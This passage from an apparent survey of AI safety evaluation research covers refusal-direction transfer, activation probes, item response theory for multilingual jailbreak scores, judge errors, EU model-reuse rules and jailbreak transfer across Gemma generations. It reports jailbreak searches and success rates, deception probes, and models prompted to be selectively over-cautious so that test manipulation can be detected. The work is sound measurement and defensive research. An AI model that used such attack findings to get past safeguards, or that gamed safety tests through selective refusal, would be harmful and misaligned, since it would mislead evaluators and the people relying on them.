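Bosco and Srinivasan also ran removal tests with general linear maps, which are weaker evidence. They made the random control perpendicular to the target's refusal direction, which would hide any tendency of the map to push every vector towards refusal. This adjustment hides much less with a rotation, because a rotated random vector is still random and already almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. In one test with a general linear map, removing a direction from Falcon-Mamba raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to 79.0%, while removing Llama's own direction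 raised it to only 50.5%. A faithful copy should do about as well as the original, so either the map added something or the estimate of Llama's own direction was poor.

### Where in the model to read the direction

Each layer computes a new output and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan found that they had to estimate the refusal direction from the new output, before the addition. Steering with that direction reduced the success rate of one class of jailbreak on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to about 6%, whether they applied it to the new output or to the running total. With a direction estimated from the running total, the success rate was 100%.

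That 100% may overstate how unsafe the model became. In a related defence that reads its direction from the residual stream, the judge counted broken, repetitive text as compliance in about nine in ten responses.

The rule can't always hold for transformers, because Wang and colleagues got their results with directions from the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that a residual-stream direction worked on Falcon-Mamba within a narrow range of strengths. A more accurate rule may be that a direction from the new output tolerates a wider range of strengths.

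Where to read the direction also depends on the model's design. In an ordinary transformer, researchers read it after the end of the request, because earlier positions have no access to what follows. In Llama, the formatting tokens before the user's request therefore carry no information about it. In LLaDA, which processes the whole prompt at once, these tokens do carry such information, and Shnaidman and colleagues found an almost equally effective direction there.

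### Recalibrating a test for each model

A safety test that reads activations therefore can't use one model's settings on another, even when both models represent harm in a similar way. The threshold is the easiest setting to overlook. Suppose a probe scores harmless requests around 2 and harmful ones around 8 on the source model, and the tester sets the threshold at 5. On the target model, the scores might be around 6 and 12. The probe would then flag every request, even though it still ranks all the harmful ones above all the harmless ones and so has a perfect AUROC.

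*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harm probes from four base models on two later versions of each. The safety direction rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC stayed about the same. However, thresholds set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

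Probes don't always transfer well between closely related models, either. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, probes trained on the safety-trained versions of Mistral and Llama had AUROCs of 0.94 and 1.00 on those versions, but only about 0.7 on the versions from before safety training. A tester can't tell from such a drop alone whether the earlier model lacks the concept or stores it differently.

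The simplest remedy is to keep the labelled requests and estimate a new direction on each model. Transferring a direction is most useful when labels for the target are scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan used between 4 and 64 labelled requests on Falcon-Mamba either to fit a map for Llama's direction or to estimate a direction from scratch, and tested both on a category of harm that was missing from those labels. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the transferred direction detected 74.2% of harmful requests and the new one 62.8%. The transferred direction had the benefit of Llama's plentiful labels, as it would when somebody wanted to use it in practice. It had no advantage on kinds of harm that the target's labels did cover.

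Transfer may also work without fitting a map between models. *Rift* (2026) trained deception probes on relative codes, which describe an activation by how it relates to others in the same model instead of by its raw coordinates. Probes trained on one model family detected lies in another with an average AUROC of 0.93.

Testers should measure false alarms and missed attacks on the target itself, whichever method they choose. Bosco and Srinivasan's first detectors had learned to recognize jailbreak wording, and they flagged every harmless request in a jailbreak template on both transformers and at both Zamba2 sites. Training on harmless examples in such templates fixed this everywhere except in Zamba2's state-space part. On RWKV-6, a well-known persona jailbreak lowered the detection rate from 100% to zero.

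A transferred probe may find nothing because the map is at fault. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on texts about the concepts they were testing. To check the map, a tester could use it to move a probe for a harmless concept that the target is known to represent. If that probe also fails, not finding a harm signal is only weak evidence that the target lacks one.

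## Whether a safety score means the same thing for different models

A probe's threshold needs recalibrating for each model, and attack success rates may also need adjusting before models can be compared. Two models can both answer 10% of harmful requests but fail on different kinds of request, or the judge scoring the answers may make more mistakes on one model's than on the other's. Psychologists who design exams have methods for finding such problems, and researchers have begun to apply these methods to safety tests.

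### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates survival among future patients. That probability depends on the range of harmful requests, the criterion for harm and the attacker's resources. They set two conditions for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, for instance, would make little sense. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates measure those probabilities accurately.

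A large comparison of 17 jailbreaks fails the first condition. It counted a jailbreak as successful if any of about fifty attempts worked, but tried each plain request only once. On Llama 2-7B, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 and the plain requests 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to that model fifty times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that was judged harmful. They used a different judge, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 0.88, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

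The same comparison does not fully meet the second condition. Its 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. In some categories, models "failed" on 80% to 94% of the requests without any jailbreak. A test with many harmless requests favours models that refuse more, so it can rank an over-cautious model above one with better judgment.

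### Separating a model's safety from an item's difficulty

Suppose a model responds safely to 95% of requests in English and 85% in Javanese. The model may be less cautious in Javanese, or a few badly translated requests may account for the whole difference. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that try to separate such causes. In a safety test, they use the pattern of safe and unsafe responses to estimate each language model's ability to respond safely and each request's difficulty.

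Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, use the following equation for the probability that model j responds safely to item i in language L:

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | the model's ability, meaning its general level of safety |
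| δ_jL | how much safer this model is in language L than in English (negative if less safe) |
| β_i | the item's difficulty in English; fewer models respond safely to a difficult item |
| γ_L | extra difficulty that all items share in language L |
| τ_iL | extra difficulty of this particular item in language L |
| α_i | the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones |

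The three terms with an L are zero in English. τ measures differential item functioning, which occurs when test-takers of equal ability but from different groups pass the same item at different rates. Here the groups are languages, so a model tested in English and Thai counts as one test-taker in each group.

A model with an ability of 1 has a σ(1), or 73%, chance of responding safely in English to an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. If the item has a gap τ of 1.5 in another language, and the other language terms are zero, the chance falls to σ(1 − 1.5), or 38%. The model's general safety has not changed, and it would do as well as before on items without a gap. A tester who used only this item would wrongly conclude that the model was much less safe in that language. With a discrimination of 2.72, the average in the study, the same gap would lower the chance from 94%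 to 20%.

In this equation, γ and τ are the same for every model, so they can change all the scores in a language but not the order of the models. A reversal such as the one between Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni in Spanish would have to come from δ.

### Choosing anchor items

Testers can't separate γ from τ using the responses alone. If every item were harder by 1 in Javanese, the equation would give the same probabilities whether γ was 1 and every τ was zero, or γ was zero and every τ was 1. Testers therefore choose anchor items, for which they assume τ is zero, and measure the other items against them.

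Zhang and colleagues first dropped requests that nearly all or almost none of the models handled safely. For each remaining request, they measured how much difficulty and discrimination differed between English and every other language. They chose the 40 requests with the smallest average difference as anchors, and kept the differences for these anchors close to zero without requiring them to be exactly zero.

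These anchors are imperfect. After the researchers removed the extreme items, a standard procedure that discards suspect items over repeated rounds left no anchors. Another statistical method flagged the 40 chosen anchors in an average of 3.0 of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the rejected candidates.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their selection method on simulated data in which they knew which items had gaps. When half the items had gaps, with equal numbers made harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors had a gap. When all the gaps made items harder, 60% of the anchors had one, which is worse than choosing at random. In a mixture based on the real estimates, 27% of the anchors had a gap.

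The one-sided case matters because a new language may well make most items harder at once. The method would then treat much of that shift as normal for the language and include it in γ. The equation could still predict the responses well, but it would misstate how much of the shift comes from the language and how much from the items.

Anchors also can't separate γ from δ. If γ and every model's δ both rise by 1, the changes cancel out. So "Javanese is a difficult language" and "all models are less safe in Javanese" are the same claim in this equation, and only differences between models in δ are informative.

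### Results in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues collected about 1.9 million responses by running each MultiJail request ten times in each of ten languages on 61 model configurations. The configurations are 16 models from five developers, each model tested at up to four sampling settings, so they provide far fewer than 61 independent data points.

On MultiJail, 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two Claude ones. Across the Grok configurations, the rate of unsafe responses was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that translation made some models safer. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but this time eight were Grok and eight were GPT. The pattern therefore isn't limited to MultiJail, although which models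 show it seems to depend on the requests.

A model that misunderstands Bengali could look safe in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues therefore used another model to check Grok's responses for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or a reply unrelated to the prompt. They found such signs in about 2.2% of responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Excluding these responses raised the unsafe rates by less than one point, and the English rate was still at least six points higher. The check can't detect every misunderstanding, such as when a model refuses because it recognized one alarming word but didn't understand the request.

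Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the item gaps, but a few bad translations had large effects. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming one. Its gap was 8.2, among the largest in the study, and 57% of the responses counted as unsafe. The models were apparently answering the harmless question, so this gap reflects a fault in the test. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. They also looked at 30 perfect translations with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One asked in Bengali for an American's Social Security number.

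The gaps were also unrelated to how many more tokens a request took than its English original. This doesn't rule out tokenizers as a cause, because Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's tokenizer to count tokens for every model. The number of tokens also doesn't show how a tokenizer splits the words that make a request harmful.

In a more direct test of what carries over between developers' models, Zhang and colleagues set aside all the responses by one developer's models and predicted them from the other four developers' results. They scored the predictions by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. A lookup of how often the other models had handled the same request safely in the same language scored 0.863, and the full equation scored 0.834. Requests that are difficult for four developers' models to handle safely therefore tend to be difficult for the fifth's. But AUROC depends only on the order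 of the predictions, so this result doesn't show that the fifth developer's failure rate was predictable.

When a whole language was hidden instead, the equation scored 0.875 with or without the item gaps (τ). The gaps didn't help because an item's gap in a language can't be estimated without testing the item in that language.

### Does HarmBench measure one trait?

The equation gives each model a single ability, which assumes that safety is mostly one trait. Zhang and colleagues supported this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits (factors) that could explain why results on different items rise and fall together. The strongest factor was 7.4 times as large as the second on MultiJail, well above their threshold of 3, but only 3.3 times as large on XSafety.

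In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about HarmBench, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard hosted at Stanford. The leaderboard has four sets of requests that could measure whether models refuse harmful ones, but models now pass 92% to 94% of the items in three of them. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still separates the models well enough to analyze. Its items are direct requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

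They compared statistical models with different numbers of abilities by hiding a fifth of the responses and predicting them. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the actual response. The best version with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, and a version with three abilities, one for each type of item, had 0.258. These correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 72% and 77% for the actual response. A version with seven abilities, one for each subject area, did hardly any better than the one with three.

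Copyright items seem to cause much of the problem. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on requests with context, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright items. As Stewart and colleagues point out, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized that text. When they removed the copyright items, including a second ability still improved the predictions, but only lowered log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278.

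### OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same items

Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning between developers, meaning that one developer's models pass an item more often than another's even when their estimated ability is the same. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They found a difference on 13 items when they matched models on a single ability estimate for all of HarmBench, but on only one item when they used a separate estimate for each type of item.

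A combined score can produce such differences. Suppose a test has 300 ordinary requests and 100 copyright requests. Developer A's models pass 90% of the ordinary requests and 50% of the copyright ones, while developer B's pass 80% of both. Every model then scores 320 out of 400. If the tester matches models on that total, the two developers seem to differ on nearly every item. If the tester instead matches models on their copyright scores, any difference that remains on a copyright item is specific to that item.

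The narrower matching doesn't show that the developers' models behave alike. In the invented example, A's models really are worse at refusing copyright requests, and matching on copyright scores hides that difference. Stewart and colleagues give a similar warning, because they estimated the narrower abilities from the same items they were testing.

Their strict cutoff, which allows only a 5% chance of any false alarm across all the items in a comparison, also misses smaller differences. With a 5% chance of a false alarm for each item instead, 50 of the 398 items still differed after the narrower matching, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Part of the excess may be spurious, because models from one developer share training methods and are not independent, but it is a reason not to say that the differences vanished.

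Groups of models can also differ greatly in safety without any differential item functioning. Models available only through a company's service passed 78% of HarmBench items, while models with downloadable weights passed 51%. No item met the strict cutoff for differential item functioning, so the gap is spread across the test rather than coming from a few unusual items.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

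*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. It estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%.

They called the first factor refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another test of harmful requests (a correlation of 0.89). Ability on each test correlated negatively, at about −0.7, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score well by answering harmless requests that look harmful. High scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench may therefore largely reflect a general readiness to refuse, as in some of the comparisons between languages.

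The other factors are harder to interpret. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, a collection of harmful requests. The contextual harm factor combines a health benchmark with AdvBench, whose requests have hardly any context.

The judges might explain these odd pairs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each benchmark with the judge its creators prescribed, and the three factors divide the benchmarks exactly by type of judge. Language models scored the four refusal benchmarks, phrase matching scored the two contextual harm benchmarks, and a classifier and a text-similarity measure scored the two truthfulness benchmarks. Some of the factors may therefore partly reflect shared judging errors. Rescoring all the responses with one kind of judge would help settle this. The researchers treat only the existence of at least two factors as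 robust.

The analysis can also be used to shorten safety tests. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten items were enough to reproduce the full ranking of models closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Software chose each item based on the model's earlier responses, so different models answered different items. Such a test is fair only if each item is equally difficult for models of equal ability, regardless of who built them.

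The fitted equation can also identify models whose scores are misleading. A model that fails easy items but passes difficult ones doesn't fit the expected pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models to be extremely cautious only on their weakest type of request, and others to be extremely cautious only when a certain phrase appeared. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a check for unusual patterns caught 90% of the first group and 97% of the second. It caught only 35% of models that were extremely cautious on every item, because their answers looked like those of a genuinely stricter model.

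### Why the studies disagree about one trait

The studies tested different behaviours. MultiJail contains only harmful requests, HarmBench also tests copyright, and the eight benchmarks also cover truthfulness and over-refusal. Testing a wider range of behaviours gives more chances to find a second trait. In their main analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also gave each model a single ability across all of HarmBench, so that analysis could not have revealed the division that Stewart and colleagues found.

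The models tested also differed. More than a quarter of Zhang and colleagues' configurations were versions of Grok, and some of these failed far more often than the rest. If a large group of models does badly on nearly every item, results across the items will be correlated, and a single trait will seem to explain them. A more varied group of models could produce a weaker first factor on the same items.

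The studies also used different standards of proof. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one factor was much larger than the next, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether extra abilities improved predictions. Both answers can be yes. Suppose a long test measures two traits equally, and the traits have a correlation of r. The ratio of the first factor to the second is then roughly

(1 + r) / (1 − r).

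The correlation between direct requests and requests with context is 0.79, which gives a ratio of about 8.5. That is higher than the ratio on MultiJail, even though the test measures two traits. Any two equally represented traits with a correlation above 0.5 would pass a threshold of 3. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore supports using one ability as an approximation, but it doesn't rule out a second trait.

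They also support their result by citing the finding that a single direction controls refusal. But a correlation between models is not evidence of a single mechanism inside each one. Developers who work hard on one kind of refusal may also work hard on the others, in which case separate mechanisms would improve together.

When comparing models, the size and direction of the second trait matter more than the standard of proof. If two traits are closely correlated, a combined score will rank most models sensibly. An average of HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is much less useful, because a model that refuses more requests does better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard.

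### Judges that err more on some models

All these analyses depend on the judge's labels, and judges seem to do much worse on disputed responses than on ordinary ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four common judges with human labels on responses to plain and adversarial requests. Half the human labels were harmful and half harmless, so guessing would match them half the time. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier matched the human labels 45% of the time for Llama 3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

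Those figures don't contradict the nearly 90% accuracy that Mu found. The researchers labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. Their results show how well judges do on difficult cases, and attacks that make many attempts will produce a lot of those.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of responses it flags as harmful that actually are. In one comparison, an attack that sends up to 10,000 altered copies of a request had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction removes false positives but doesn't add harmful responses that the judge missed, so the corrected rate can never be higher than the original.

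A full correction uses both kinds of error. Rearranging Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the expected score gives the true rate α from the share of harmful answers that the judge catches (TPR) and the share of harmless ones that it flags (FPR):

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction gives 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5, for both of the equally safe systems that scored 0.46 and 0.60 in the example. To use it, testers need human labels for each model, including labels for responses the judge rated safe.

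Several judges are not a substitute for human labels. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Judges can also disagree widely, as in *MultiBreak* (2026), where two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

Some disagreements are about what counts as safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that the Haiku judge marked most responses in one category as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. More accurate reading would not resolve that disagreement. The tester has to define harm first, which is part of what Chouldechova and colleagues ask for.

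### Judges in other languages

Judges may also make more mistakes in some languages than in others, and this would look like a difference in safety. Suppose a model answers 20% of requests harmfully in both English and Igbo, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers in both. If the judge catches 95% of harmful answers in English but 70% in Igbo, the measured rate of harmful answers would be 21% in English and 16% in Igbo.

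In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o judged the same responses twice, in the original language and in English translation. It marked more of the Igbo and Swahili responses as harmful after translation. GPT-4o may have missed harm in the originals, or the translations may have made harmless answers look harmful. In contrast, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that judging was more accurate without translation in preliminary tests.

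Differences between languages sometimes remain when the scoring is checked more carefully. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares the drawbacks of safety training in Korean, Thai and Chinese with those in English. The gaps remained when a second judge scored the responses and when the first judge scored English translations. Both judges were GPT-5 models, so they may share weaknesses. All three languages also have much more training data than Igbo.

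Human checks show roughly how finely testers can compare languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that success rates from a language model judge differed from those from people by 5 to 9 points, depending on the language. Sarvam-M, one of the tested models, had rates from 67% in Punjabi to 75% in Bengali, a spread that judging error alone could explain.

Zhang and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.2, agreed well with human labels overall. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 1.00 in Swahili, 0.96 in English, and about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. With only 30 responses per language, one or two disagreements can change these figures a lot. Two of the paper's authors did the labelling, relying on Google Translate for most languages.

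They also checked whether judging errors explained the item gaps. Disagreement between three judge models was only weakly related to the size of a gap, although it was higher for the hundred largest gaps (17.7%) than for the rest (9.8%). This check can't detect mistakes that all three judges make. If all three missed the same harmful content in Javanese, the equation would treat Javanese as an easier language.

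The unsafe rate can depend more on how testers count incoherent, or "invalid", replies than on which model judges them. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) gives two judges' labels for Llama 3-8B's responses to MultiJail. In Swahili, GPT-4o marked 129 of 311 responses unsafe and 94 invalid, while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 133 of 315 unsafe and 71 invalid. If invalid replies stay in the total, the unsafe rate is 41% by GPT-4o's labels and 42% by Claude's. Without them, it is 59% and 55%.

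Few researchers have tested LLM judges properly in languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 33 relevant papers in a large archive of language research, and many relied on a single judge. Some of the judges' apparent error may come from the human labels. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, agreement between native speakers on a similar scale fell from 0.86 in English to 0.70 in Bengali.

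Refusals are probably easier to compare across languages than harmful answers. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found, in a check of 185 responses, that both of its judges agreed with people more often about whether a model had refused than about whether it had complied unsafely. The paper used refusal as its main measure and reported unsafe compliance separately.

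## Using one evaluation suite to certify many systems

Errors in judging and translation matter more when somebody uses a score to approve a product. Broadly, a certificate is any statement by a regulator, an industry body or the developer that a system has met a safety standard. To certify many systems with one set of tests, a tester can run the tests on every system, or a developer can test one model and argue that another is similar enough to share its result.

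Arguing from similarity is a recognized method in safety engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a new medical diagnosis tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe too. The paper warns that such analogies weaken as systems differ more in architecture or context. A new interface can itself be a large difference if it accepts photographs or speech, because that changes the input representation.

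### When EU rules let a model share another's assessment

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*).

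The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers reuse. Every signatory must consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation. For a particular risk, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" if certain conditions are met.

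| Applies to | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reference model | It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office |
| Reference model | The developer who relies on it knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards |
| Reference model | There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable |
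| New model | The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about |
| New model | It scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk |
| New model | There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it higher |

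The developer must allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it can skip independent external evaluation of that risk before release and need not give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the new model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers can be exempt from publishing summaries for such models. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

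The benchmark scores in these conditions measure what a model can do, not how often it refuses. This makes sense for weapons and cyber-attacks, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge poses little danger even if it complies readily. But the reference model may be acceptable only because of its safeguards. A new model with the same knowledge and weaker refusals would score the same, and only the condition about known differences would exclude it. A developer who has tested refusals only in typed English may not know of any difference.

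Adding image input would be hard to overlook, because the Code lists processing several modalities among the capabilities that can create risk. The conditions for reuse don't mention tokenizers, image encoders or languages. They also allow reference models that predate the chapter and may never have had a full assessment.

The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risks. The same combination would strengthen the reuse rule, because a new model would have to match the reference model's refusals without exceeding that model's capabilities.

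### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether a new version of a model inherits its predecessor's safety result. Mitra used software to search for a varied set of jailbreaks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, starting from HarmBench's 400 text requests, and then replayed each set on the other three generations. An attack counted as successful if a judge model classified the response as harmful and not a refusal. The table shows success rates, and those in the third column are averages over three searches.

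| Model | Plain requests | Attacks found on this model | Attacks found on other generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 7B | 5.2% | 21.3% | 4.7% to 7.9% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 5.2% | 19.0% | at most 7.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 11.3% | 33.7% | 4.5% to 6.7% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.4% to 2.8% |

Attacks succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2, the model it replaced, so a tester who assumed that Gemma 2's result still applied would have underestimated the attack success rate by 14.7 points. Replaying attacks from the other generations would not have revealed the problem either, because they worked on Gemma 3 less than 7% of the time. Attacks found on Gemma 3 itself worked five times as often.

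The replayed attacks succeeded less often than plain requests on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. A jailbreak made for another model can be hard for the target to read or can alert it to an attack. The comparison is rough, because the plain set and the attack sets contain different mixtures of requests, but it suggests that adding old jailbreaks to a test doesn't necessarily make the test harder.

A fixed set of plain requests also put Gemma 3 last and Gemma 4 first, although Mitra ran them only once per model. This suggests that a static benchmark might not miss Gemma's decline and recovery entirely, as Mitra argues it would. The plain requests did underestimate the level, since their 11.3% is a third of what a direct search found.

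The main limit of the study is that Mitra ran only three searches per model, each from a different random seed. All three results for Gemma 3 (32.9% to 35.2%) were higher than all three for Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) and for Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). But if two models were equally safe, chance could divide six results into two groups of three in 20 equally likely ways, and two of those would separate the models completely. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

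2 / 20 = 0.10,

which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even when the results don't overlap at all. With four searches per model, complete separation would give 2/70, or about 0.03. Mitra makes no claim of statistical significance and recommends at least five.

The judge's labels are another source of uncertainty. A larger model confirmed 34 of the 46 harmful labels that Mitra rechecked. The searches kept the attacks that the judge scored highest, so they probably kept some that it mislabeled as harmful. This would inflate the success rates of attacks tested on the model they were found on more than those of replayed attacks. But even if a quarter of the successes on Gemma 3 were false, its rate would be about 25%, still far above the replayed rate.

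The definition of success matters even more. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, and by that measure 44% to 46% of replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 3. A reader of that version would have concluded that attacks transfer well between generations.

Mitra suggests that adding image input may have disturbed Gemma 3's safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest of the four. The generations also differ in size and training, so the cause is unknown. These differences also mean the study doesn't directly test the EU rule, which would usually exclude a successor more capable than its reference.

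The results by category support the Code's practice of comparing one risk at a time. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, success on cybercrime requests fell from 83% to 2%, while success on misinformation requests fell only from 80% to 53%. An overall score would not show this difference.

### AILuminate's common tests

AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives every system the same tests. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the family has 59,624 prompts and 477 images and has been used to test 109 models. The safety benchmark covers twelve kinds of hazard and, according to MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, about half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. Each test is a single prompt and reply, so the results don't cover longer conversations.

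The benchmarks differ in the languages and kinds of input they cover.

| Benchmark | Input | Languages | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | text | English, French, some Chinese | public grades in English and French |
| Jailbreak v0.5 | text, or text with an image | English | draft, with unnamed open models |
| Jailbreak v1.0 | text | English | results for eight open models |
| Regional research | text with an image | Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean, Japanese and others | pilot of over 7,000 prompts |

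None of these benchmarks covers speech, and the evidence on images is thin. *AILuminate* (2025) reports an early image pilot in which commercial systems gave unsafe responses less than 1% of the time and open systems up to 14% of the time. The pilot covered only four kinds of hazard, so testers can't compare its rates directly with the text results.

Grades are relative to reference systems. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says the references for version 1.0 represent the best open models of 15 billion parameters or fewer. A system earns "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit, which is fewer than 0.1% violating responses. A system that fails on 1.6% of prompts would be Good if the reference fails on 2%, but Fair if the reference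 fails on 1%. A regulator can therefore learn little about how often a system fails from a grade without its date and reference.

Adapting the suite's prompts to each language should make the tests more realistic, but it can also make scores harder to compare across languages. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes prompts that native speakers check for local relevance, and hazard definitions that researchers adapt to each region. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) sets a goal of at least six Asian regions and eleven regional dialects. If the Korean and Tamil tests contain different requests, a difference between their scores may come from the requests instead of the system.

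The international network of government AI safety institutes met similar problems in a joint exercise led by Singapore and Japan. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that experts translated or checked questions from three existing benchmarks in ten languages, from French and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. The questions covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. The experts also assessed how well automated judges performed. They lacked detailed, standard scoring rules and had no method for controlling subjective differences in grading and translation. The network warns readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether any tested system is fit for release, so the exercise can help in designing a multilingual certificate but can't serve as one.

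### The same attacks on eight systems

MLCommons has also tried a common suite of jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) chose 24 harmful requests for each of eleven hazards. They sent every request to eight open models, first unchanged and then inside jailbreaks from published research and other existing sources. Eleven jailbreaks gave usable results. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

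Few of the systems were close to that average. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues say these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Testing the models on harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks would help separate these explanations, as it does in tests of ciphers.

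The plain-request rate of 11.08% also doesn't estimate ordinary risk, because it depends on which requests were chosen as well as on the models. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of twelve screening systems, then favoured those that most of the systems had handled safely. This selection suits a test of jailbreaks because it leaves room for safety to get worse.

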